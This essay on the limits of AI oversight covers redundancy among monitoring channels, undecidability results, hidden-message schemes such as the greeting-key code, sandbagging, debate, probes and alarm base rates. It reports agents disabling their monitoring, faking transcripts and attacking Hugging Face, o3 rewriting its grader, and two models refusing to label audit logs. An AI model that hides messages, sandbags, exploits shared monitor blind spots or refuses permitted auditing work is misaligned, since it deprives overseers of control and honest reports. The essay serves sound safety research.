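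Mahran proves a general version, the *redundancy bound*. Suppose the observed system controls one channel, the other channels stay accurate, and the overseer accepts a set of readings only if some possible situation would produce all of them. The system can then pass its real situation off as another exactly when the two situations produce the same readings on every other channel and different readings on the one it controls. With cameras 1 and 2, a system that controls camera 1 can pass a off as c, or b as d, and the reverse. With all three cameras, controlling camera 1 doesn't let it pass any situation off as another.

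The protection depends on the overseer comparing the readings. If she looks at camera 3 only when another camera breaks down, the fake works. She also has to know which combinations of readings are impossible. For the light, she can work that out from the wiring, but she has no complete list of what an AI agent might legitimately do. If an agent's log shows that it opened a file it didn't mention in its answer, it may be hiding something or it may just have been thorough.

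For an AI, the channels might be its final answer, its written reasoning, a system log and a probe that reads its internal activity. Mahran points out that asking a model to explain itself adds no independent channel, because the model writes the explanation too. A log is better, provided the model can't write to it or switch it off. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one agent had disabled automatic alerts to its security team and another had removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating.

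### When no monitor can tell alone

The join assumes that somebody combines the observations. Control engineers have studied what happens when nobody does, or when it happens late. They model a machine as a finite set of states that produces a sequence of events, including faults that no sensor reports directly. In 1995 Sampath and colleagues introduced *diagnosability*, which means that an observer can always detect a fault within a bounded number of steps after it occurs. Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis (2000) extended the idea to several sites that report to a coordinator. They described three protocols, which differ in what the sites compute, what they send and how the coordinator decides, and gave conditions for each that an engineer can check in advance.

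Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, introduced a related property called *joint observability*. It holds if the observers' complete records, taken together, always settle whether the machine behaved properly. Let $L$ be the set of all possible runs of the machine, $K$ the set of proper ones, and $P_i(\rho)$ what observer $i$ records of run $\rho$. Joint observability holds exactly when there is no pair

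$$\rho \in K, \quad \rho' \in L \setminus K \quad \text{with} \quad P_i(\rho) = P_i(\rho') \text{ for every } i.$$

The condition for leaving a trace, applied to whole histories, is that no bad run looks like a good run to all the observers at once.

*Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) gives an abstract example that translates easily to an AI agent that handles payments. The agent alternates between getting an approval and making a payment, but it may finish with extra, unapproved payments. One monitor records only approvals and another records only payments.

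Suppose the agent gets one approval and makes two payments. The approvals monitor records one approval, as it would after one proper transaction, and the payments monitor records two payments, as it would after two. Neither record is suspicious by itself, but comparing the totals shows that a payment is unauthorised. Monitors that work separately can therefore miss deception that is obvious from their pooled records.

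Tripakis and Rudie study a stricter condition that rules this out by requiring that at least one observer can always tell on its own whether the run was good or bad. They credit a student, Martijn Goorden, with noticing that joint observability doesn't guarantee this condition.

The stricter condition is more practical because an algorithm can check it. Tripakis proved that joint observability is *undecidable* for two or more observers, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every finite-state system whether the pooled records are enough. An algorithm does exist for one observer. When there are two, each record keeps its own events in order but doesn't show where they fell among the other's. Runs can also be arbitrarily long, so a checker may have to track an unlimited backlog of events that it has matched with one record but not yet with the other.

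Sengupta and Tripakis (2002), in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable*, proved a similar result for fault diagnosis by two or more observers who share what they see. Messages between the observers always arrive, and in order, but can take any length of time.

The difficulty remains even when the messages are short. Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, considers two monitors that each send one bit to a coordinator, which decides by whether the bits differ. Yin proves that no algorithm can determine, for every finite-state system, whether the monitors can choose their bits so that the decision is always right.

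The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of two-way substitutions can turn one word into another. For example, if *ab* can become *ba*, and *c* can become *bb*, then *abc* can become *bac* and then *babb*. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm solves every problem of this kind. Yin shows that an algorithm for the monitoring question would solve them all, so no such algorithm exists. The monitoring question is decidable, however, if the coordinator raises the alarm whenever either monitor does, or only when both do.

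These results rule out a general tool that could certify any scheme, but they don't make any particular system impossible to check. The payments example is easy to check, and if runs have a maximum length, a computer can in principle compare them all. The designer therefore faces a trade-off. Pooled records can reveal more than separate alarms, but no general method can confirm that they reveal everything. Requiring that some monitor can always tell the difference on its own makes the check possible, but it rejects the payments system, where pooling would have worked.

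Engineers have also found intermediate conditions that they can check. Cabasino, Giua and colleagues prove that two related properties are decidable, and they calculate when the sites must synchronise with the coordinator so that it detects an illegal run immediately. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* adds a deadline, requiring some observer to detect the fault before the system violates its safety specification, and gives an efficient test for this. Basilio and Lafortune, in *Robust codiagnosability of discrete event systems*, allow for local observers that fail, like an unreliable camera on the stairs. All of these tests require a complete model of the machine, which nobody has for an advanced AI.

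### Content that inspection cannot find

So far, the monitors have missed deception because they did not cover the place where it occurred. Deception can also be invisible in text that they read in full.

Suppose an honest AI opens each reply with "Hi" or "Hello", choosing at random with equal odds. A deceptive AI shares a *key*, a secret string of random bits, with an accomplice. For each reply, it takes the next bit of its message and the next bit of the key, and writes "Hello" if they differ and "Hi" if they match. The accomplice uses the key to recover the message. Without the key, the greetings look just as random as the honest AI's, whatever the message is, so a monitor that reads them can only guess which AI it is watching.

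A thousand replies would carry 125 bytes this way, which is plenty for a password.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that language models can hide arbitrary messages in text that is indistinguishable from their ordinary output. Other results they cite show that some hidden messages can't be removed without changing what the text means. They conclude that even a superintelligent overseer could not, by inspection alone, determine whether a program contains a hidden message or a planted vulnerability. (Their own proposal, consensus sampling, instead compares the probabilities that several models give to the same output.)

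These proofs rest on assumptions that may not hold for a given AI. In the greeting scheme, the AI and its accomplice need a key that the monitors don't have, and they can use it only once. The honest AI must choose its greetings at random, and the deceptive AI must use each greeting with exactly the same probability as the honest one. Schemes that stretch a short key over many messages also assume that the monitors can't break standard cryptography.

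An encoding stays hidden from a monitor that reads one reply at a time if it doesn't change how often each of the monitor's cells comes up. Mahran shows how testers can exploit this condition by changing the questions, since an encoding may meet it for one set of questions but not another. If testers find questions to which an honest AI would always reply "Hello", they can detect a deceptive AI that still varies its greetings. Only encodings that never move a reply out of its cell stay hidden for every set of questions. For example, a monitor that deletes extra spaces before it reads can't detect a message hidden in those spaces.

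How much this helps depends on whether a program or the model itself does the encoding. A program that runs a language model can read the model's exact probabilities for each next word and choose words to match them. A model encoding unaided would have to keep track of the key and its own probabilities as it wrote, which is probably much harder.

The results about code have a different basis. Kalai and colleagues cite Fred Cohen's 1987 work on computer viruses. Cohen showed that for any virus detector, someone can write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict is wrong, so no detector is right about every program. The proof doesn't show how often a good detector would be wrong about the programs people want to check.

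The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, once approved by the US standards agency NIST, shows why a planted weakness can be hard to establish. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. Nobody could tell from the constants whether anyone had done so. Kalai and colleagues note that it emerged years later that the generator contained a deliberate backdoor from the National Security Agency.

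### Why real systems may leak more

An AI can also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. Mahran proves that an AI that draws every distinction a weaker model draws could, in principle, give exactly the same replies as that model. No test of its behaviour could then tell the two apart.

Pretending to be more perceptive is harder. An AI that can't tell two questions apart has to treat them alike. If the questions have no correct answer in common, it will get at least one wrong by giving the same answer to both. If it guesses at random instead, it has at most a one in four chance of getting both right. If testers ask each question five times, its chance of a perfect score falls below one in 1,000.

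Doing well on a test can therefore show that an AI can draw a distinction, but an AI that does badly may still be able to draw it. Mahran concludes that a safety case must assume the model is cooperating if it argues from behaviour alone that the model lacks an ability.

This is the worst case, and Mahran acknowledges its idealisations. The proof shows that a rule for perfect imitation exists, but not that an AI could find or follow it. To pass for a weaker model, an AI has to know which mistakes that model would make. If it gets them wrong, a monitor may detect the difference. Even then, an odd pattern of mistakes does not prove concealment, because an honest model might make the same ones. Testers therefore need honest models of similar ability for comparison.

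An experiment that Mahran discusses gives some idea of how hard concealment is in practice. Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) told models to sandbag while a monitor read both their reasoning and their answers. When the models didn't know about the monitor, it approved only 2 to 6% of the successful attempts. When they knew about it and tried to hide what they were doing, it approved 16 to 36%, so it still caught most of them. Trying to hide the sandbagging also made it less successful for most of the models. Mahran suggests that one computation produces both the reasoning and the answer, so disguising the first can disturb the second. However, the models were not told what the monitor checked, and a model that could practise against it might do much better.

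Mahran's theory also treats perception as exact, so a monitor either can or can't separate two situations. Real differences are often slight, but a monitor can detect slight differences by combining many observations. Suppose the deceptive AI gets its odds a little wrong and writes "Hello" 55% of the time instead of 50%. One reply is almost no evidence of this, but over 1,000 replies the expected number of "Hello"s is 550 instead of 500. A monitor that raises the alarm above 525 would have a miss rate and a false alarm rate of only about 6% each. If the AI deceives its overseers only rarely, they have less evidence to combine.

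The theory also leaves out memory, since it assumes that each reply depends only on the current input. When an agent works for days, monitors have more to compare, because what it does on Thursday can contradict what it reported on Monday. But memory would also let the agent learn what does and doesn't set off an alarm.

Overseers can also alter a model and see how its performance changes. Tice and colleagues (2025), whose results Mahran analyses, added random noise to the internal weights of language models. Models doing their best got worse, but models that were sandbagging often got better. When the prompt told the model to underperform, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. The noise probably disrupted the sandbagging before it destroyed the underlying ability. This doesn't contradict the theorem about perfect imitation, which covers only tests that leave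 the model unchanged. The method requires access to the weights, and the evidence was much weaker for a model that had an incentive to underperform but no instruction to do so.

Leaks of this kind may not last. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor that works well on one model needs testing again on the next.

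## From visible evidence to recognised deception

All five auditors had Martin's forged receipt in front of them, and none noticed that the restaurant closes on Mondays. A monitor can also have a complete record of what an AI did and still miss the deception, either because it never looks at the right entry or because it reads the entry and draws the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evidence that went unexamined for about seven months. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of an AI's work, for cases where its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It disclosed three incidents in July. In August, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had left out.

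Monitors that read one transcript at a time miss failures that show up only across several, according to Stein, Brown and colleagues in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. The payments agent is a simple example, because each of its two totals looked right on its own but they didn't match each other.

A record shows an AI's actions more clearly than its intent. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on LessWrong, points out that an AI that fails a test by mistake and one that fails it deliberately could produce the same transcript. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of transcripts from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one agent says it can't reach the required accuracy and stops after using only half of its budget, although other models have completed the task. It may have been sandbagging or may just have given up too early.

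### Eliciting latent knowledge

Overseers would have to infer less if the AI told them what it knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) why it is hard to train an AI to do this. An AI's latent knowledge is everything it has worked out internally, including what it never states.

Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible course of action, and its owners pick a course whose predicted video shows the diamond in place. Some of these courses keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks the same in both cases, but the AI had to take the picture into account to predict the video, so the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere inside the AI.

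Developers could extract that information by adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on situations where people can check the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* would find and report the AI's information about the diamond, while a *human simulator* would work out and report what a person watching the video would believe.

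Write $D$ for the set of training questions, $T$ for the translator and $H$ for the simulator. People judge every situation in $D$ correctly, so

$$T(x) = H(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

So any score that depends only on the answers in $D$ is the same for both. The two differ only when people are fooled, which is when the owners most need the truth.

Better checking makes $D$ larger. If inspectors sometimes opened the vault, training would penalise a reporter that predicted only what the video suggests. A reporter could avoid that penalty by predicting what the inspectors would conclude, and a clever enough thief might leave a replica that fools them too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider other ideas, including training that favours simpler or faster reporters, and look for a case where each would fail. For instance, favouring simpler reporters might fail if the AI's concepts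 were very unlike ours, because translating them might require a more complex reporter than imitating a person would.

These worst cases show that the training methods come with no guarantee, but not that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. The same ambiguity still affects any monitor that learns from human labels. It may learn to recognise either deception itself or what the labellers would call deception, and a test marked by the same labellers can't distinguish the two.

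### The skill needed to recognise manipulation

A monitor as capable as the AI it watches might not need human labels. In an online discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano suggested that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose an attacker drafts a hundred messages, predicts how each would affect the reader and sends the most misleading one. An equally skilled monitor can make the same prediction about the message that arrives, then block it or explain the error to the reader.

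Christiano qualified this in several ways. The comparison is less clear when nobody can draw the line between helping someone think and manipulating them, and there is no agreed definition of ideal deliberation to use as the standard. An attacker may also know things about other people that the monitor doesn't.

The attacker also has the advantage of seeing all hundred drafts, while the monitor sees only one. Even if the monitor can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, it may not be able to tell whether a message is persuasive because the attacker selected it for that or because it makes a good case. Christiano expected that after a few such messages the monitor would notice that the errors kept pushing in the same direction. This would help against a long campaign, but a single message that persuades someone to hand over a password leaves no pattern to notice.

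The argument also needs a monitor that is both highly capable and trustworthy, and developers may not have one. FAR.AI's deception team (2026) built a demonstration of each half of this problem in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. One model judged the safety of transcripts accurately, except when a transcript showed a copy of itself helping with bioweapons. It recognised its own work without any label and always declared these transcripts safe.

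The other demonstration used a weak monitor. A model wrote a program that handled only the one test case it knew about, and added a dubious argument for why it hadn't written a general solution. The monitor, a small language model, accepted this even though its instructions explicitly warned it about that trick. The FAR.AI researchers built the monitored model in each demonstration to misbehave, so the demonstrations show that these failures are possible, but not how common they are.

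### Debate

A weaker judge might do better with help from a second strong AI. *AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AIs to argue for opposing answers in short statements. A person then decides which AI was more truthful and useful, and only the winner gets a reward.

In the forged receipt example, one debater says the dinner was genuine, and the other replies that the restaurant closes on Mondays. The judge only has to look up the opening hours, which she would not have thought to do by herself. The proposal depends on the premise that sustaining a lie is harder than refuting one.

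Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives some support for this. A judge with limited time who listens to one untrusted adviser can settle questions whose answers have short proofs. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle what theorists believe is a much larger class of questions. These include which player can win certain board games from a given position, where a full proof might have to cover an enormous number of possible replies. The debaters follow only one line of play, and each has an incentive to pick the line that shows the other's claim is false.

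In the original paper's experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel's value. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) came closer to real use. Judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, after a debate between models that had read them. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without any help, and AI judges got 76%, compared with 48%. A program verified the debaters' quotations from the story, so the judges always had some firm evidence.

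Debaters may not be able to play perfectly. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after people acting as debaters ran into it. A dishonest debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion. One step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. If there are 1,000 steps and the honest debater challenges one at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the bad one. It can truthfully say that the argument contains a mistake, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

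*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules of debate to deal with this. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The prover must then dispute one of the probabilities, and the debate continues on that step.

Now the honest side doesn't need to find the flaw. Faced with 1,000 steps that all look fine, the estimator can give each one a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only

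$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

so the conclusion is in doubt. The prover gains little by disputing any one step, because even if the step is certainly true, the estimate was off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

However, the estimator could give the same reason to doubt a sound argument with 1,000 steps. The protocol's guarantee therefore requires *stability*, which roughly means that a true claim must have an argument whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Under that condition, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

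An argument with several separate lines of evidence is more likely to be stable. The case against Martin is like this if the restaurant was closed, the client was abroad and the receipt number belongs to another table, because a little doubt about any one of these hardly matters. A long mathematical proof is not stable if every step is essential and each carries a small doubt. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter in AI oversight have stable arguments. The guarantee depends on having a stable argument, so people would have to check this condition for each kind of question.

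### AI auditors on agent logs

Developers already use a simpler method, in which they give an AI a log and ask whether anything is wrong. METR had no reliable way to check how well this worked, so it built its dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts.

It mainly covers *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming. METR found 103 cases of reward hacking that nobody had asked for. It found no natural cases of serious sandbagging, so it produced most of the sandbagging examples by instructing a model to underperform or sabotage the task. Another model then removed any mention of the instruction from the transcripts. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80 to 90% of the misbehaviour.

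A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of the models METR had used and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. They kept the instructions close to METR's to make the results comparable, and added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for ordinary users. They also tried two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs, so an overseer relying on those two would have had no audit. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have overcome the refusals.

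At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking but only around 80% of the sandbagging, even though METR says the test cases are often obvious. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item about the study, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71 to 81% for sandbagging.

In one case of reward hacking that every auditor caught, OpenAI's model o3 had to build a system that solves programming problems. It noticed that it shared some code with the program that would grade it, and it changed the grading function so that every submission passed. It also wrote in its reasoning that this would give a perfect score. The auditors missed subtler cases.

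OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 98% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, that ratio implies that about one log in 30 contains misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but look extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

An estimate can allow for the auditor's known errors. If an auditor catches a share $r$ of bad logs and flags a share $f$ of good ones, and it flags a share $a$ of all logs, then the share of bad logs is

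$$\pi = \frac{a - f}{r - f}.$$

Suppose $r$ is 98%, $f$ is 5% and the auditor flags 6.86% of the logs. Then 2% of the logs are bad. If the false alarm rate were really 5.1%, the answer would be 1.9%, which is close enough for most purposes. But when bad logs are very rare, the same small mistake ruins the estimate. In a million logs, a tenth of a percentage point is about 1,000 false alarms, which would hide ten real cases.

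Auditors can also question a model as well as read its logs. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the checks that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. A coin toss for each model would get all five right one time in 32. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

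In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify these by questioning the models, examining their internal activity or training them further, but could not do so reliably. Both studies used only five models, but together they suggest that success against an AI that isn't hiding is little evidence of success against one that is.

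### Reading the records of the Hugging Face incident

The largest public test of AI reviewers so far came out of a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Two METR staff members and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. At six hours a novel, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them.

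The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes several problems with the agents' work. One reviewing agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

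The reviewers also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, with an innocent-sounding description. The reviewer that wrote this up did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were organising the attack.

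Both reviewers could see the stolen credentials and the false description, but they failed to recognise the deception. Adding a second reviewer made the result worse.

METR did not catch a reviewer lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. There was some reason to worry, because the reviewers were partly reading about copies of their own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the agents in the incident were running, according to Redwood Research's edition of the report.

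The attacking agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They found a way to make one command appear as another, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it notes that a sufficiently good fake might not be detectable from the transcript at all.

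METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' mistakes, and that better instructions would have prevented some of them. But it says a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available, so the realistic alternative was a much less complete review.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and monitors can read it. In METR's dataset, access to this reasoning made a large difference to detecting sandbagging and little to detecting reward hacking. METR suspects this is because a cheat has to appear in the code the model submits, whereas a deliberately poor answer looks like an ordinary poor answer.

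But the sandbagging models had little reason to keep their plans out of their reasoning. METR had told them to avoid getting caught in their code and outputs, and they often stated the plan outright in their reasoning. In one transcript, the model writes that it wants to sabotage the task and will make a subtle mistake on purpose. METR also tried rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages, and the monitors did almost as well. This tests whether a monitor can cope with an odd style, but not whether it can cope with a model that leaves the plan out.

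A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's assessment of its security incidents, reports that a monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

In fact, Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude may have believed what it wrote. If so, it wasn't deceiving anyone, but its explanation misled the monitor as much as a lie would have. A model trying to deceive its monitor could write the same thing.

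Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports further evidence that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. This fits the sandbagging experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel, where the monitor approved more of the sabotage once the models tried to disguise their thinking.

These results suggest running the monitor twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it. The first run can catch a model that states its plan, and the second can catch one whose reasoning makes a harmful action seem innocent. Running both also produces more false alarms, since honest work can look strange without its explanation. A monitor that flags 50% of harmful actions is useful only if it flags a far smaller share of harmless ones.

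### Looking inside the model

*White-box* methods read a model's internal activity, while *black-box* methods use only its inputs and outputs. The usual white-box tool is a *linear probe*. At a chosen point in its computation, the model's activity is a long list of numbers $h$. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if

$$w \cdot h + b > 0,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Researchers set both by training the probe on examples that they have labelled honest or deceptive.

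The FAR.AI team argues that probing a model's internal representations is the most promising route to a lie detector. A model that keeps up a consistent false story probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. A probe can use that representation, so it doesn't have to be as capable as the model. It also has no goals, so the model cannot persuade it to collude.

To show what black-box methods can miss, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal. The model denied it convincingly unless the questioner gave a password. A monitor might notice the odd use of the word, but could not tell from the denials that the model was lying.

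*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a larger exercise of this kind. Researchers gave a model the hidden aim of behaving however it thought the scoring programs used in AI training would rate highly. The audit found signs of this aim in the training data and in the model's internal activity. It also found a method that needed no access to the internals, which was to have the model write both sides of a conversation. The imaginary user sometimes revealed things that the assistant would not. However, according to the FAR.AI team, the group of auditors with only black-box access failed to find the aim.

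Probes also face the problem of latent knowledge. Researchers can label only the examples they can judge, so a probe may learn to detect something that merely accompanies deception in those examples, such as an unusual tone or a statement most people would recognise as false. The FAR.AI team acknowledges that a probe can pick out the wrong representation, and that little research has explored whether probes work on unfamiliar cases. A language model used as a monitor may handle new situations better than a probe because it can draw on much more knowledge about the world.

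Training could also teach a model to hide its deception from a probe. The FAR.AI team thinks this is less likely than learning to hide it from a black-box monitor, because ordinary training puts more pressure on a model's outputs than on its internal activity, and because suppressing existing representations tends to make a model less capable. The team reports surprisingly little evasion of probes in its recent experiments. That result applies to typical training, and developers who train a model directly against a probe should expect more evasion.

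In its essay, the team argues for further research but gives no detection rates. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the second team failed even though its tools included white-box methods, which is a reason not to rely on those methods yet. For now, a probe is an additional source of evidence that takes little compute. It reads the model's internal activations, which, unlike the answer and the reasoning, are not written for an audience.

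### Ten deceptive logs in a million

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare enough. Suppose ten logs in a million are deceptive, and a monitor catches 98% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. On average, it will catch 9.8 of the ten but also flag about 10,000 of the 999,990 honest logs, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the logs is deceptive, the share of alerts that are real is

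$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $r$ is the share of deceptive logs the monitor catches and $f$ is its false alarm rate. The same monitor looks very different as $\pi$ changes:

| Deceptive logs per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,600 | 9,800 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is realistic. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of overstating success in about the same share. A monitor for behaviour that common can be useful straight away. The last row is closer to what people fear most, which is a rare and carefully chosen deception by an AI that otherwise behaves well.

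Test results can hide this problem because testers include many bad cases to measure the miss rate. In the human-reviewed part of METR's dataset, 1,676 of the 2,690 transcripts show some labelled behaviour and 1,014 are benign. If a monitor flagged 85% of the first group and 5% of the second, about 97% of its alerts would be correct. If ten logs in a million were deceptive, only about one in 6,000 of the same monitor's alerts would be correct.

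Adding monitors can make this worse. Suppose there are five, that they make independent errors, and that an alarm from any one of them counts. An honest log now has to get past all five, so the false alarm rate rises to

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%.$$

The five monitors would catch practically all of the ten deceptive logs instead of 9.8, but they would raise about 49,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Requiring three of the five to agree would cut the false alarms to about ten in a million logs and still catch practically all of the deceptive ones. This improvement depends on the monitors' errors being independent, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

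The more usual solution is to check each alert again, more carefully. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude never saw anything the first pass missed, and four known cases are too few for a useful estimate of the miss rate.

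People usually make the final check, and when real cases are rare, they often miss them. Voss's blog post on human attention describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, published in *Nature*, in which trained observers missed about 7% of the targets in images when targets were common and at least 30% when they were rare, even if they had heard about the effect beforehand. Voss also cites estimates that 85 to 99% of hospital monitor alarms are false or need no action, and says that nurses stop responding to them as a result.

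At ten minutes each, 10,000 alerts would take one person most of a working year to review. If that person missed 30% of the real alerts, the scheme would catch about seven of the ten deceptive logs instead of 9.8, and it would catch some of those only months after the deception happened.

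## Whether more monitors mean fewer misses

Many arguments for distributed monitoring rest on a multiplication. Suppose five monitors watch an AI, each misses 10% of its deceptions, and a single alarm is enough to catch it. If their errors are independent, knowing that one monitor missed a case tells us nothing about whether another did. The chance that all five miss the same deception is then

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

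or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of the deceptions are of a kind that none of the five can recognise, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar examples. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The chance that all five miss is now

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^5 \approx 0.05.$$

That is 5,000 times higher, but someone who tested the monitors one at a time would get the same results in both situations.

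| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

With the blind spot, the second monitor nearly halves the misses and the others barely reduce them further. A sixth monitor that was much worse overall would help more if it failed on different cases. If it missed 40% of all deceptions, including 40% of those in the blind spot, it would cut the joint miss rate from 5% to 2%.

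The 5% figure also depends on the AI not choosing its deceptions to exploit the blind spot. If it knew which deceptions the monitors could not recognise, it could use only those, and the miss rate would be 100%.

### Majority votes and the effective number of monitors

Schemes that count votes usually rely on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under this theorem, if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they vote independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as voters are added. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine.

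By the same arithmetic, majority voting increases misses when each monitor is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of nine monitors recognises some subtle kind of deception only 30% of the time, a majority will recognise it only 10% of the time. Voting can therefore make detection worse on some kinds of deception even when the monitors score well on average.

To measure how far a group falls short of independence, statisticians use a formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. Suppose there are $k$ monitors, and the correlation between two monitors' errors averages $\bar{\rho}$ over all pairs. A correlation of 0 is what independence would give, and a correlation of 1 means that the two err on exactly the same cases. The *effective number of monitors* is

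$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each monitor's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Correlation multiplies this by $1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}$, which has the same effect as having fewer monitors. As $k$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\bar{\rho}$, so with a correlation of 0.5, adding monitors never reduces the variance below that of two independent ones.

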